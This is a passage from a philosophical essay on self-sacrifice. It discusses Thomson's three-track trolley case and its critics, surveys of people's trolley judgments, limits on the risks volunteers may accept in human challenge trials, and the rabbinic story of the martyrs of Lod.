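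Thomson could answer that her rule covers only costs that people may refuse to bear. The bystander may then blacken someone's toenail, because its owner ought to have sacrificed it, but he may not take a life. The revised rule fits the cases better, but Shaver asks why it should be true. If the bystander may refuse to die because people may give their own lives special weight, that explains why he may spare himself, but not why he must spare the worker, whose life is not his own.

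Kamm offers examples in which people do seem to be allowed to impose costs on others that they could permissibly refuse to bear themselves. A government may draft someone who had no duty to volunteer. A witness may give evidence that convicts another person, though he need not testify against himself. In her example closest to the trolley case, someone puts a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill one other person. She thinks this is permissible even for someone who would not put up the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards him instead.

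She makes the same point about rescues. A swimmer who needs the only life preserver may keep it and let five others drown. If he doesn't need it, he may throw it to the five and let one other person drown, though that person would prefer to have it and would have had no duty to give it up. Thomson could reply that the swimmer only lets someone die, while the bystander kills. This is fair, but it rests on Foot's distinction between harming and not helping. If throwing the switch is wrong because of that distinction, then it is wrong whether or not the bystander would sacrifice his own life.

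William FitzPatrick, an American philosopher, objected in 2009 that the thefts and the trolley differ in another way. A thief takes directly from his victim, whereas the worker dies as a side effect of diverting a danger from other people. Shaver, who reports this objection, thinks that Thomson can resist it because she does not have to argue from thefts and can rely on our agreeing, when we consider the three-track case, that the bystander may not kill the worker. If so, it matters a good deal how many people agree.

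### What happens when the third track is gone

Even if it is wrong for the bystander to kill the worker when he could die instead, it might still be permissible when he does not have that option. Kamm compares this to stopping a murderer. Killing the murderer is wrong if shooting him in the leg would stop him, but it may be permissible if shooting him in the leg is impossible. One might object that the cases differ because the defender ought to choose the leg shot, while the bystander may decline to die. Kamm answers that an option can affect what is permissible even if the person may decline it. For instance, someone who can choose between himself and another person might be required to treat the two alike, and this requirement would not apply to someone without that choice.

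This is only a possible reply, and Kamm doesn't think she needs it, because she believes the bystander may turn the trolley onto the worker even when there are three tracks. But it shows that Thomson has to defend her move to the ordinary case separately. Her defence, the claim about decency, has an odd result. A bystander who knows he would not have died for the five could hand the switch to a woman who would have. Shaver points out that she may then throw it, unless the worker's lack of consent rules this out. Yet the worker is in the same danger whoever holds the switch, and he would hardly feel less wronged if a braver person killed him.

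Thomson does not think willingness settles every case. She thinks that the driver of the trolley, who would otherwise kill the five, must turn it onto himself if he can. If he can't, he must turn it onto the worker, even if he would never have turned it onto himself. A bystander at the switch who would not turn it onto himself may not turn it onto the worker. Thomson treats the driver differently because he would be killing the five, not just letting them die, which is the distinction Foot draws. Kamm adds that this distinction permits too much, because it would also let the driver press a button that drops the fat man in front of the trolley if he had no other way to avoid killing the five.

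### The worker's consent

The bystander who would have died for the five is a better test of Thomson's conclusion, because nobody can accuse him of hypocrisy. Her only objection to his throwing the switch is that the worker has not agreed. FitzPatrick and Shaver both find this unconvincing. People who thought the bystander may throw the switch already knew that the worker had not agreed, and they thought the five deaths mattered more. Shaver also observes that if the lack of consent is enough to make throwing the switch wrong, Thomson did not need the third track.

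Fischer, in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, gives a more sympathetic account. He takes Thomson's main insight to be that nobody may force you, in the name of morality, to do more than morality requires of you. The worker is not obliged to die for the five, so whether to do so is his decision, and a bystander who throws the switch makes it for him.

Kamm replies that killing the worker is not the same as demanding that he volunteer. She thinks the bystander may impose the loss, but the worker may also fight back, for example by sending the trolley back the way it came. A bystander who throws the switch also has to accept that someone else could have turned the trolley onto him. Fischer could answer that permission to resist will not comfort a worker who has no switch of his own.

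*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2013) denies that the bystander takes over the worker's decision. It defines violating someone's autonomy as making a decision for them, without their consent, that they are or will be able to make themselves. Since only the bystander can throw the switch, it argues, he decides nothing that the worker could have decided. This seems too quick, because if someone shouted the question to the worker, he could say whether he is willing to die, even though he cannot reach the switch. His claim not to be killed should not depend on whether he is within earshot.

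The disagreement therefore comes back to Foot's question, from forty years earlier, of whether a person may kill one to avoid letting five die. Thomson admitted she knew of no convincing account of why duties not to harm should be stronger than duties to help. Fischer gives a psychological answer, arguing that people could not care about morality, and so could not keep a moral community together, unless harming were harder to justify than allowing harm.

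### A consequentialist at the switch

An act consequentialist counts the survivors. Of the seven people on the tracks, two survive if the bystander does nothing, and six survive if he throws the switch either way. By that count, doing nothing, which Thomson permits, is the only wrong choice. As with the grenade, which way he must throw the switch depends on whether he or the worker has more years left. If the bystander has more, he must kill the worker.

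If the only tracks are the main one and the left-hand one, the consequentialist says that the bystander must turn the trolley onto himself, and so rejects Thomson's starting point. Someone who can't bring himself to do what he must should still do the next best thing. Shaver, who does not argue as a consequentialist, makes this point about a bystander who is too frightened to turn the trolley onto himself. If he also lets the five die, he makes things worse.

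A consequentialist can also explain why killing the worker seems so ugly. People who compare their own lives with a stranger's are likely to overrate their own, so we have good reason to distrust anyone who concludes that the worker should die. This is a reason to toss a coin. Thomson rejects the coin toss because the bystander would be imposing an even chance of death on the worker for a rescue that the bystander need not attempt. Consequentialists reject this objection because they don't accept that the rescue is optional.

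If Scheffler's multiplier lets a bystander count his own life ten times, then even with only ten years left he may kill a worker with sixty rather than die himself. He may not do nothing, because turning the trolley onto the worker saves four lives on balance without harming himself. So a theory that lets people favour themselves but has no constraint against killing permits him to impose a sacrifice on the worker that he won't make himself, which Thomson thought nobody could dare to do.

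### Asking people

In a study published in 2011, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser presented the three-track case to visitors to Hauser's online test. In their story, Jesse's foot is stuck in the left-hand track, and one person is walking along the right-hand track. They asked what Jesse should do, and in another version they replaced "Jesse" with "you".

Di Nucci, who reports their figures, thought they had tested the wrong thing, because Thomson uses the three tracks to change people's minds about the ordinary case. In December 2011 he gave 152 people both cases in an online survey. One group saw the case with self-sacrifice first and another saw the ordinary case first. A control group first saw three tracks with a stranger on each side track, and then the ordinary case. The answers to the case with self-sacrifice came out like this:

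| Who answered | Onto the other person | Onto oneself or Jesse | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and Hauser, "Jesse" | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Huebner and Hauser, "you" | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Di Nucci, three tracks first (74 answers) | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Di Nucci, ordinary case first (42 answers) | 36% | 31% | 33% |

Huebner and Hauser go too far in concluding, from how few people would let the trolley run on, that Thomson's intuition is "radically at odds" with common sense. Thomson permits the bystander either to sacrifice their own life or to do nothing, so she only has to reject turning the trolley onto the other person. More than half of Huebner and Hauser's participants did not choose that option. However, she presents it as one her readers will obviously refuse, but between 35 and 48 per cent of people chose it.

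In the ordinary two-track case, 39 per cent of the 75 people who had first seen the self-sacrifice version would throw the switch, compared with 67 per cent of the 45 who saw the ordinary case first and 56 per cent of the 32 in the control group. Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson, since people were less willing to throw the switch after considering a third track that led to themselves.

Di Nucci's evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between 39 and 67 per cent is unlikely to be chance, but those groups differ both in whether they had seen a self-sacrifice case and in whether they had seen any earlier case. The control group is meant to separate the two, but if one applies his statistical test to 39 per cent of 75 people and 56 per cent of 32, chance alone would produce a gap that large about nine times in a hundred, which is above the usual limit of five. The groups are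 also uneven in size, and if some people gave up partway through, those who stayed in each group may not be comparable.

Other researchers have asked about self-sacrifice without presenting it as an alternative to killing someone else. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate interventions from 1 (completely disapprove) to 6. When the intervention was throwing a switch, the students approved about equally of killing themselves (3.87) and killing another person (3.98). When it was a fall from a footbridge, they preferred jumping (3.78) to pushing someone else (3.31). In a second study, 422 mostly Iranian students used a scale from −3 to 3, and the average rating was 0.82 for sacrificing oneself, −0.14 for sacrificing a stranger and −0.67 for sacrificing a close relative. Losing a child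 or a parent would hurt most people terribly, so people don't approve of a sacrifice just because it hurts the person who makes it.

In experiments published in 2014 by the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues, over 90 per cent of participants said that the moral course was to sacrifice oneself to save others, but far fewer said they would do it. Sachdeva and colleagues cite work by Swann's group in which Spaniards approved more of dying to save other Spaniards than of dying to save Americans. Sinn's *For the Greater Good?* (2010) reports that people with strong ties to their country were willing to die for their countrymen.

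The wording of the question also changes the answers. Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2020), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, used four stories. In one, releasing a hatch on a submarine lets air through to the crew but crushes whoever lies beneath it. Participants judged either whether it was wrong to do this or whether they should do it, and the person under the hatch was either a crewmate or the participant.

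Among 198 German speakers and among 273 Americans, people were more likely to call it wrong to sacrifice the other person than to sacrifice themselves. When asked what they should do, they treated the two alike. The difference was clear in only two of the four stories. In a further experiment, the researchers also asked whether the act was right and whether one should not do it. People favoured the other person only when asked whether the sacrifice was wrong. With the other wordings, they tended to approve more of sacrificing someone else.

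### What the answers can show

Thomson's claim is about what the bystander may do, but Huebner, Hauser and Di Nucci asked what he should do. Respondents who thought the bystander may either throw the switch or leave it alone had no suitable answer to choose. The 61 per cent in Di Nucci's first group who would not throw it may include people who simply prefer not to kill anyone. Bahník and colleagues' results suggest that the wording matters, since questions using "wrong" and "should" drew different views of self-sacrifice.

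Suppose, though, that seeing the third track really does turn people against throwing the switch. Di Nucci considers two explanations. They may notice something morally important that they had overlooked, or they may merely identify with the worker because they have imagined themselves on a side track. If they merely identify with him, the effect is little evidence about permissibility. Readers who first imagined being one of the five might become more willing to throw the switch, and that would not show that Thomson was wrong. A study that asked readers to imagine this first would be a useful test.

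The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues doubt that trolley cases measure utilitarian thinking. They found that people who approve of killing one to save several are not especially concerned about the good of everyone alike. In later work they measured willingness to harm some people for the greater good separately from impartial concern for everyone, and found that the two are barely correlated among ordinary people. To measure impartial concern, they asked, among other things, whether a person must give up a leg to save someone's life.

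A person who turns the trolley onto the worker and a person who turns it onto himself both save the five, and a consequentialist may approve of both. But the person who kills the worker may be thinking mainly of himself rather than impartially, and we can't tell which from his answer. Choosing to turn it onto himself is better evidence of impartiality, though Swann's results give us reason not to take that choice at face value.

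Such studies can't settle what is permissible, because a majority may be wrong. But they can undermine an argument that relies on agreement, such as Thomson's as Shaver reads it. They also undermine arguments against her that rely on nearly everyone's confidence that the bystander may throw the switch, if that confidence drops by a third or more after one extra question.

### Saving one when you could save two

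An extra option also creates a problem when nobody has to kill. In a case the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017, two children are about to die, and you can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, since nobody has to give up their arms. It seems wrong to save only one, because the other child would die for no reason. But if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it appears you ought to save neither child rather than save one. That is absurd, especially as advice to someone who dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other.

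Horton's solution makes your duty depend on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you are unwilling to lose your arms, you may do nothing, but if you are willing to lose them for one child, you must save both. Pummer (2019) raises two objections in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. First, everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on this view nobody who does so to help others ever does more than they must. Second, suppose two people both do nothing. One was willing to lose his arms but loved them too much, and the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that only the first, who is more generous, did wrong.

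Pummer rejects the inference instead. In his example, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into red-hot coals. A second button would also drop you into the coals, but it would save another child's foot as well as the hundred children. You are permitted to press neither. It is wrong to press the first when you could press the second, but nobody would say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if you are not going to do the best thing, you are permitted to do the next best. The permission is conditional, so saving only one child in Horton's case is still wrong.

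Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains how a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. He scores each act on the reasons in its favour and on any prerogative, which is a permission that can justify an act without making it better. In his illustration, doing nothing scores 1 for reasons and 10 for prerogative, because it saves your arms. Saving one child scores 5 for reasons and saving both scores 10, with no prerogative for either. An act is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh its reasons and prerogative together. Doing nothing is permissible because its total of 11 is more than the 10 for saving both children. Saving one is wrong because its total is only 5, though there is more reason to do it than to do nothing. Gordon-Solmon (2020) says more simply that only your interest in keeping your arms excuses you, so once you give them up, you have no excuse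 for leaving a child behind.

In Horton's case, saving only one child is wrong when you could save both, but permissible when only one is in danger, even if you would have left a second child to die. Thomson reasons the opposite way about the ordinary switch. She says that because the bystander would have refused to sacrifice himself, he may not turn the trolley onto the worker even when he has no option of sacrificing himself.

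Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert hold that people's permission to favour themselves counts for less against a constraint than against the duty to do good. If so, the bystander may let the five die to save himself, but he may not kill the worker to save himself. So if he could turn the trolley onto the left-hand track and be killed himself, he may not turn it onto the right-hand track and kill the worker. Without the left-hand track, his own survival is no longer at stake, and the question is whether he may kill one person to save five others. One can therefore accept Thomson's view of the three-track case without accepting her view of the two-track case.

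The cases differ most if the person refuses to do the best thing. Pummer's conditional permission seems clearly right for the rescuer who will save only one child, because saving one leaves nobody but the rescuer worse off than if he had done nothing. If the bystander with three tracks won't turn the trolley onto himself, Shaver would let him turn it onto the worker as the next best act. But the worker would have lived if the bystander had done nothing, so he can complain that he is dying in the bystander's place.

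## Volunteers for risky experiments: limits on the danger one may accept

Unlike the worker on the trolley track, who never agreed to die for anyone, healthy volunteers in a human challenge trial agree to let researchers infect them with a disease, either to test a vaccine or to study the illness from its first hours. The infection does the volunteers no medical good, but the findings may help many other people.

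Researchers have deliberately infected volunteers with influenza since the 1930s, and the danger in such "challenge trials" has so far been small. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, as of 2020 there were no reported deaths in recent challenge trials and lasting harm was extremely rare, though that record would omit unpublished complications. Ethicists mostly argue about trials that nobody has run, in which volunteers would accept a much greater risk.

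### The British COVID-19 trial

A conventional vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants catch the disease in their ordinary lives. In 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed a quicker method in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. Researchers would give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them all to the virus. The volunteers would be healthy, perhaps between 20 and 45, and from places where the virus was spreading. Recruiting there reduces the added danger, because someone who already has a 30 per cent chance of catching the virus adds at most 70 percentage points to that chance by volunteering.

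The British government commissioned a group to develop a challenge trial that year, as Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London recounts in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first volunteers entered the study in March 2021. All 36 were aged 18 to 30, and none had had COVID-19 or a vaccine against it. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, the researchers checked their hearts, lungs and blood for anything that might make the disease worse. They then put a small dose of virus into each volunteer's nose, kept everyone in quarantine for at least 14 days and followed them for about a year. Six also received an antiviral drug as a precaution.

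Two of the 36 had developed antibodies before the exposure, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the other 34, 18 developed a sustained infection. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that most of these had mild symptoms and none became seriously ill, and *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* reports no serious adverse events. The infected volunteers did slightly worse than the others on tests of memory and thinking over the following year, though none noticed a lasting problem.

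The trial could not make a vaccine available sooner, because Britain had been vaccinating people since December 2020. Conventional trials had finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast.

Researchers have continued to infect volunteers deliberately. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, exposed British adults who already had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus and found them hard to infect. In August 2026 MUSICC, an international project led by Imperial College, was recruiting participants for its second COVID-19 challenge study. In September Canada's first influenza challenge study was under way in Montreal and Halifax (Chin, *A Canadian first*, 2026). In October American researchers published a trial in which they gave 45 healthy adults dengue, a disease that earlier immunity can make worse (Frontier,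 *Dengue virus controlled human challenge reveals that preexisting immunity shapes viral replication*, 2026). In Vietnam, which has no specific rules for such trials, 242 health students surveyed cautiously supported them but found them less acceptable than ordinary clinical trials (Kestelyn, *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*).

### The doctor who is also a subject

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 defendants, most of them doctors, over murderous experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment included ten principles for research on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code, which Shuster (1997) reprints in *Fifty Years Later*. The first principle requires voluntary consent. The fifth bars any experiment that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps", when the doctors running it "also serve as subjects". The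 sixth limits the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies.

Consequentialists can easily accept the sixth principle, since it only requires researchers to weigh the risk against the good. The fifth is closer to a constraint, because it applies no matter how important the problem is.

The exception may have been a response to the defence's argument that American researchers also ran dangerous experiments. The best-known example was the army doctor Walter Reed's yellow fever work in Cuba in 1900. While Reed was in Washington, two of his colleagues, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear, let infected mosquitoes bite them. Carroll recovered, but Lazear died at 34 (MDDUS's *DIY research*). Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, argues that the prosecution wanted an exception so that the Nazi doctors could not compare themselves with Reed. Leo Alexander,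 one of the prosecution's medical advisers, suggested naming the yellow fever experiments in the Code.

Without the exception, the fifth principle would impose a self-regarding constraint on a doctor who experiments only on herself, since it would forbid her to accept probable death for the sake of medicine. The judges did not go that far, though they qualified the exception with "perhaps". Whatever their motive, they seem to have thought that she has an option to sacrifice herself.

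But the exception covers doctors who "also" serve as subjects, so there may be other subjects. It would then let a doctor expose other people to probable death as long as she joins them, and it is hard to see why her courage should make that permissible. Thomson thought that even a bystander who would have died for the five may not make that choice for the worker. The other subjects, unlike the worker, have agreed to take part, but whether their agreement is enough doesn't depend on whether the doctor joins them. Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out.

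One defence of the exception is that a doctor who takes the risk herself gives good evidence that she thinks it worth taking. But she may be braver than her subjects, or care more about the discovery. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, cite a history of self-experimentation that lists eight scientists who died from their experiments. They also mention Barry Marshall, whose work may have saved millions of lives. He swallowed bacteria to show that they help cause ulcers. Pugh and his co-authors would mostly leave people free to experiment on themselves in private, but think the norms of research apply once someone wants to publish the results.

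### What the rules leave to committees

No country has adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, report that most regulations today set no maximum risk for adults who consent. Neither American federal rules nor the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets a numerical limit. The federal rules require a review board to approve a study beforehand and to check that its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. The Declaration requires the importance of the research to outweigh the risks, and adds that the search for knowledge may never take precedence over participants' rights and interests.

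The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) come closest among international guidelines to setting a ceiling on risk. They rule out some risks, such as those of deliberately infecting healthy people with Ebola or anthrax, even when the research is very valuable and competent adults would agree to it. For people who can't consent, research that offers them no benefit may pose only minimal risk, or slightly more if it has compelling social value.

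The committees therefore make most of these decisions, and Segal and Wendler say that most committees regard some risks as too high even for willing adults. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists several limits that ethicists have proposed. One is a 1 per cent risk of death. Another is the risk that living organ donors accept, which for kidney donors is now about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower. A third proposal, for challenge trials, rules out any infection that is irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal. If read strictly, this rule would have stopped the British trial, because COVID-19 occasionally kills healthy young adults.

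### Why a volunteer's agreement might not be enough

Segal and Wendler imagine a study in which ten competent adults accept a 50 per cent risk of death for a one-in-10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the total benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong, mainly because of what it does to the ten.

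They explain this by the limits of consent. I can make it permissible for you to enter my home by inviting you in, but I can't make it permissible for you to enslave me by agreeing to it. They offer two reasons for such limits. One is that we are better off without unlimited power to consent, because people make mistakes and very few would benefit from being able to agree to something so harmful. The other is that people who treat my agreement as permission to harm me severely fail to respect me, because they don't take my interests seriously, even if I want them to go ahead.

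Their example makes the limit on acceptable risk look more obvious than it is. Many people don't think slight improvements for millions are worth five deaths, whether or not the five volunteer. If the study had a good chance of saving hundreds of lives, it would be much less clear that the volunteers' consent makes no difference.

Some critics of challenge trials doubt that the volunteers really consent, because nobody could say exactly how dangerous a new virus was and volunteers may wrongly believe that taking part will protect them. Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, replies that people can understand that a risk is uncertain and accept it, as the first astronauts did. If some volunteers misunderstand, researchers can explain better and test their understanding. He suspects that some critics would take volunteering itself as proof of a misunderstanding, which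 would mean that nobody could freely choose to take a great risk for others.

A death in a trial could also make the public distrust doctors and refuse vaccines. Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, says a utilitarian might turn away a willing volunteer likely to suffer serious injury if the injury would damage trust. He thinks a Kantian would find it harder to overrule her for such a reason. Segal and Wendler object that the trust argument makes the limit depend on publicity, so a dangerous study might become acceptable if run in secret or while a war distracted the public. Różyńska (2022), in *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments*, still defends a ceiling partly on grounds of trust.

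The remaining argument concerns the researcher who infects the volunteer. Even if the volunteer may risk her life, researchers may owe the people in their care more protection than those people ask for. The case resembles that of the surgeon and the heart donor, except that removing a heart can hardly be separated from killing the donor, whereas the researcher wants the volunteer to catch the disease and recover. Under the doctrine of double effect, the researcher may accept some risk of the volunteer's death if the reason is serious enough. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* uses a version of the doctrine to argue that a dangerous study needs social value even when its subjects are willing and well paid. That argument gives researchers a duty not to run dangerous and pointless studies, but it doesn't set a maximum risk for valuable ones.

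### Why soldiers may accept more

In *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that policy should promote the general good and respect people's choices about their own lives. When a well-informed person volunteers for a study whose benefits outweigh its risks, both aims favour letting her take part. On this view, the risk must be proportionate to the benefits, but there is no fixed upper limit.

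Eyal reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, which Quigley summarises. Most moral philosophers reject rules that hold whatever the consequences, and a challenge trial could conceivably prevent a catastrophe, so no limit on risk can be absolute. Quigley notes that a rule against accepting more than a 1 per cent risk could still hold in every trial that anyone is likely to propose.

Quigley argues from the risks society already accepts, so that his argument also covers ordinary cases. The philosopher Alex London had proposed judging research risks by comparing them with the risks of similar activities, such as volunteer firefighting. Quigley asks why the comparison should stop there. People may join the army in wartime, and those who landed in Normandy on D-Day are heroes. Soldiers are paid, but if ethicists worry that money distorts people's choices, an unpaid volunteer should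 worry them less. People may also risk their lives climbing without ropes, and it would be odd to allow a risk taken for thrills but forbid the same risk taken for the sake of others.

Segal and Wendler answer that some climbers could not find the same meaning in anything safer, while people who want to help others have plenty of safer ways to do it. That is often true, but someone who wants to help end a particular epidemic may have no safer way. Their better objection is that comparisons don't explain why the accepted risks are acceptable, since armies, for example, may ask too much of their recruits. The rabbis' comparison with everyday risks had a similar weakness, because it assumed that people are right to take dangerous jobs.

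### A hundred volunteers

Suppose a challenge trial with 100 volunteers has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a vaccine forward by four weeks, and each week of delay causes 1,000 deaths. The trial's expected benefit is then 400 lives saved. The volunteers are young, and each would live another 60 years if they did not die in the trial.

| | Risk of 1 in 10,000 each | Risk of 1 in 10 each |
|---|---|---|
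| Expected deaths among the 100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one dies | About 1% | Over 99.99% |
| Life expectancy each volunteer loses | About 2 days | 6 years |
| Chance of saving the four weeks needed to break even | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400 |

An act consequentialist approves of both trials unless there is a better way to get the same benefit. On this view, the trial would still be right if all 100 volunteers were certain to die, and volunteering might also be a duty. If each volunteer accounts for an equal share of the benefit, each saves four lives in expectation. Even with Scheffler's multiplier of ten, a one-in-ten risk of dying counts as only one life, so a person would not be permitted to refuse. This is very hard to believe. It helps the consequentialist a little that a trial with plenty of volunteers loses almost nothing when one withdraws.

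Most of the arguments for a ceiling are weak when the risk of death is one in 10,000. That is about the same as a kidney donor's risk, so anyone who thinks people can consent to donation can't easily object to it. Suppose ten of the hundred volunteers have badly misunderstood what they agreed to. Each would lose about two days of life expectancy, and the chance that any of them dies would be one in a thousand. The researchers have no reason to expect a death, so the fifth principle of the Nuremberg Code doesn't apply.

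If the risk of death is one in ten, the same ten people lose six years each and one of them will probably die. The researchers know beforehand that about ten volunteers will die, though not which ones, so the fifth principle clearly forbids the trial. Distrust also becomes a serious concern. If news of the deaths led people to refuse the vaccine and 400 more died as a result, the trial would have done more harm than good. Only the arguments that appeal to proportion or to soldiers are as strong at this higher risk. Westreich estimates that soldiers under artillery fire may run a risk of up to 20 per cent, so Quigley has no reason to set the limit at 10 per cent.

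Kant objected that people who are inoculated bring the illness on themselves, and the size of the risk mattered little to him. His objection therefore seems to apply to both trials.

It also matters whether one counts the risk to each participant or the total risk to everyone in the trial. Eyal points out that critics of COVID-19 challenge trials often feared that someone would be hurt, but overlooked that conventional trials involve far more people. If a conventional trial adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 30,000 participants, the expected number of deaths is 0.03, three times as many as among the hundred participants in the challenge trial. Other things equal, a consequentialist therefore prefers the challenge trial, while someone concerned with the risk to each person prefers the conventional one.

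### A ceiling for people who make mistakes

The calculation for the one-in-ten trial assumes that the estimates are correct. Researchers tend to think well of their own studies, some volunteers want to be heroes, and committees are under pressure to approve trials in an epidemic. Suppose committees receive fifty proposals for trials like this one. Each appears likely to save 400 lives, but only one would, and the others would save nobody. If the committees approve them all, about 500 volunteers will die to save 400 patients. A ceiling on risk that blocked all fifty would result in about 100 fewer deaths, even though it would block the good trial.

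At a risk of one in 10,000, the fifty trials together would cause an expected 0.5 deaths, so the same mistakes are no reason to block them. On these figures the ceiling should be 8 per cent, where the fifty trials would kill 400 people. A rule consequentialist can defend this ceiling without claiming that anyone who accepts a greater risk disrespects herself. The rule is justified because committees that follow it save more lives than those that judge each case on its merits.

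Some rule utilitarians similarly defend a ban on taking one's own life, even to benefit others. People in despair often misjudge how much good their death would do, and some wrongly believe that their families would be better off without them. A ban protects them from those mistakes, though it also prevents the rare sacrifice that would have helped. The argument is much weaker for a ban on endangering oneself in general, which would also stop firefighters, kidney donors and the passer-by in the tunnel, who can see for himself that five people will drown. A rule that allowed dangerous rescues but not hopeless ones would probably save more lives.

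Rule consequentialists disagree even about the narrower ban on suicide. In *Rule Consequentialist Perspectives on Suicide*, Nayır (2018) revises Brad Hooker's theory and concludes that such a theory can't forbid people to end their own lives. The disagreement is partly about which rules would work best, and that depends on how often people are mistaken and how many of them a ban would protect.

A constraint doesn't depend on such facts. If committees improved, so that one proposal in twenty was as good as it looked, twenty trials would kill 200 volunteers and save 400 patients. The rule consequentialist should then raise the ceiling to 20 per cent. People who oppose the one-in-ten trial because it disrespects the volunteers have no reason to change their minds, since each volunteer still faces the same danger.

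Segal and Wendler's theory is partly consequentialist and partly constraint-based. They criticize the argument from public trust as "contingent and unstable", but their own argument from our interests also depends on facts. They accept that if people never made mistakes, it might be best for us to be able to consent to almost anything. They also focus mainly on what the power to consent does for the person who has it. But people who don't yet know whether they will be volunteers or patients might want volunteers to have more of that power, since in the single trial ten people die and 400 live. Only the argument from respect would support a limit on risk whatever the facts were.

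Rule consequentialists have trouble with the case of a committee that knows it is reviewing the one good trial. Act consequentialists would tell it to go ahead, and they think it irrational to let 400 people die for the sake of a rule whose purpose is to save lives. A rule consequentialist can reply that committees often feel sure, and that a rule they could set aside whenever they felt sure would prevent very few mistakes. Hooker's theory also includes a rule that people should prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. If the disease were ten times as deadly and the good trial would save 4,000 people, that rule might well override the ceiling on risk.

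## One life for a whole community: whether numbers change the rule

Hooker would let people break a rule to prevent a disaster, and many who think it wrong to die for one other person also make an exception when enough lives are at stake. The best-known case in Jewish law is the story of two brothers, Pappus and Lulianus, and the town of Lod in Roman Palestine. Someone had murdered a ruler's daughter, and the Romans threatened to kill all the Jews of Lod unless they handed over the murderer. The brothers were innocent, but they confessed. The Romans executed them and spared the town.

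The Israeli rabbi Eliezer Melamed tells the story this way, following Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator on the Talmud. Melamed thinks nobody has to try to save individual people if the attempt will probably kill him, yet he calls those who die as the brothers did holy. He relies on a saying in the Talmud that nobody can stand in the section of the next world kept for people whom the government executed. The rabbis asked whether this meant Akiva and his colleagues, whom the Romans also killed. They decided it did not, because such men would have been great without martyrdom. In the translation in Sefaria's *Bar Cochba Tragedy and the Ten Martyrs of Faith*, they conclude that it must mean people like the martyrs of Lod, who were not scholars. So the brothers owe their place entirely to how they died, though Akiva had ruled that one's own life comes first.

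The Talmud does not explain why they died, but according to The Jerusalem Post, Rashi does. The historian Hayim Lapin, in *Pappus and Julianus, the Maccabaean martyrs, and rabbinic martyrdom history*, distinguishes five early traditions about the pair, none of which includes a false confession. In one of the oldest, an emperor, probably Trajan, confronts them in Laodicea, probably the Syrian city, and dares their God to rescue them. They answer that they deserve death for their own sins, and that if he spares them, God has plenty of bears and lions to kill them. In another, their captors give them water in coloured glass so that they will seem to be drinking wine offered to pagan gods, and they refuse it.

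If the Talmud praises the brothers for refusing idolatry, the praise is not evidence about dying for other people, because Jewish law already requires a person to die rather than worship idols. Rabbis who use Lod as a precedent for self-sacrifice therefore depend on Rashi's version of the story, which he wrote more than nine hundred years after the event. His version still shows what he and his readers found praiseworthy.

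### Why the brothers might be an exception

The obvious explanation is that two lives are fewer than a town's. Another is that a community has a standing that a crowd of individuals lacks. A reader of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham's website suggested that the brothers had little to lose because they were under the same threat as everyone else. Abraham replies in *Source for the obligation to give up one's life* that by confessing, they took on more danger than they shared with the town.

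His reply is good if the Romans might have relented or killed only some of the Jews. If the massacre was certain, the brothers gave up a few days at most. Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Palestine under British rule, held that someone who will soon die in any case has a duty to give up that short time to save another person's lasting life. By that rule, the brothers only did their duty, and Oates would have had to leave the tent if leaving had been sure to save his friends.

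The sources also differ on who was in danger. In Melamed's account the Romans threaten the Jews of Lod, while in Roth's summary in *Pappus and Julianus* they hold all Jews responsible for the murder. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that a whole people has a special claim on its members.

### Handing someone over

The case would have been different if the town had picked two men and sent them out. The Tosefta, an early rabbinic collection, describes attackers who order a group of Jews to hand over one member to be killed, or all will die. The group may not hand anyone over, even though everyone will then die.

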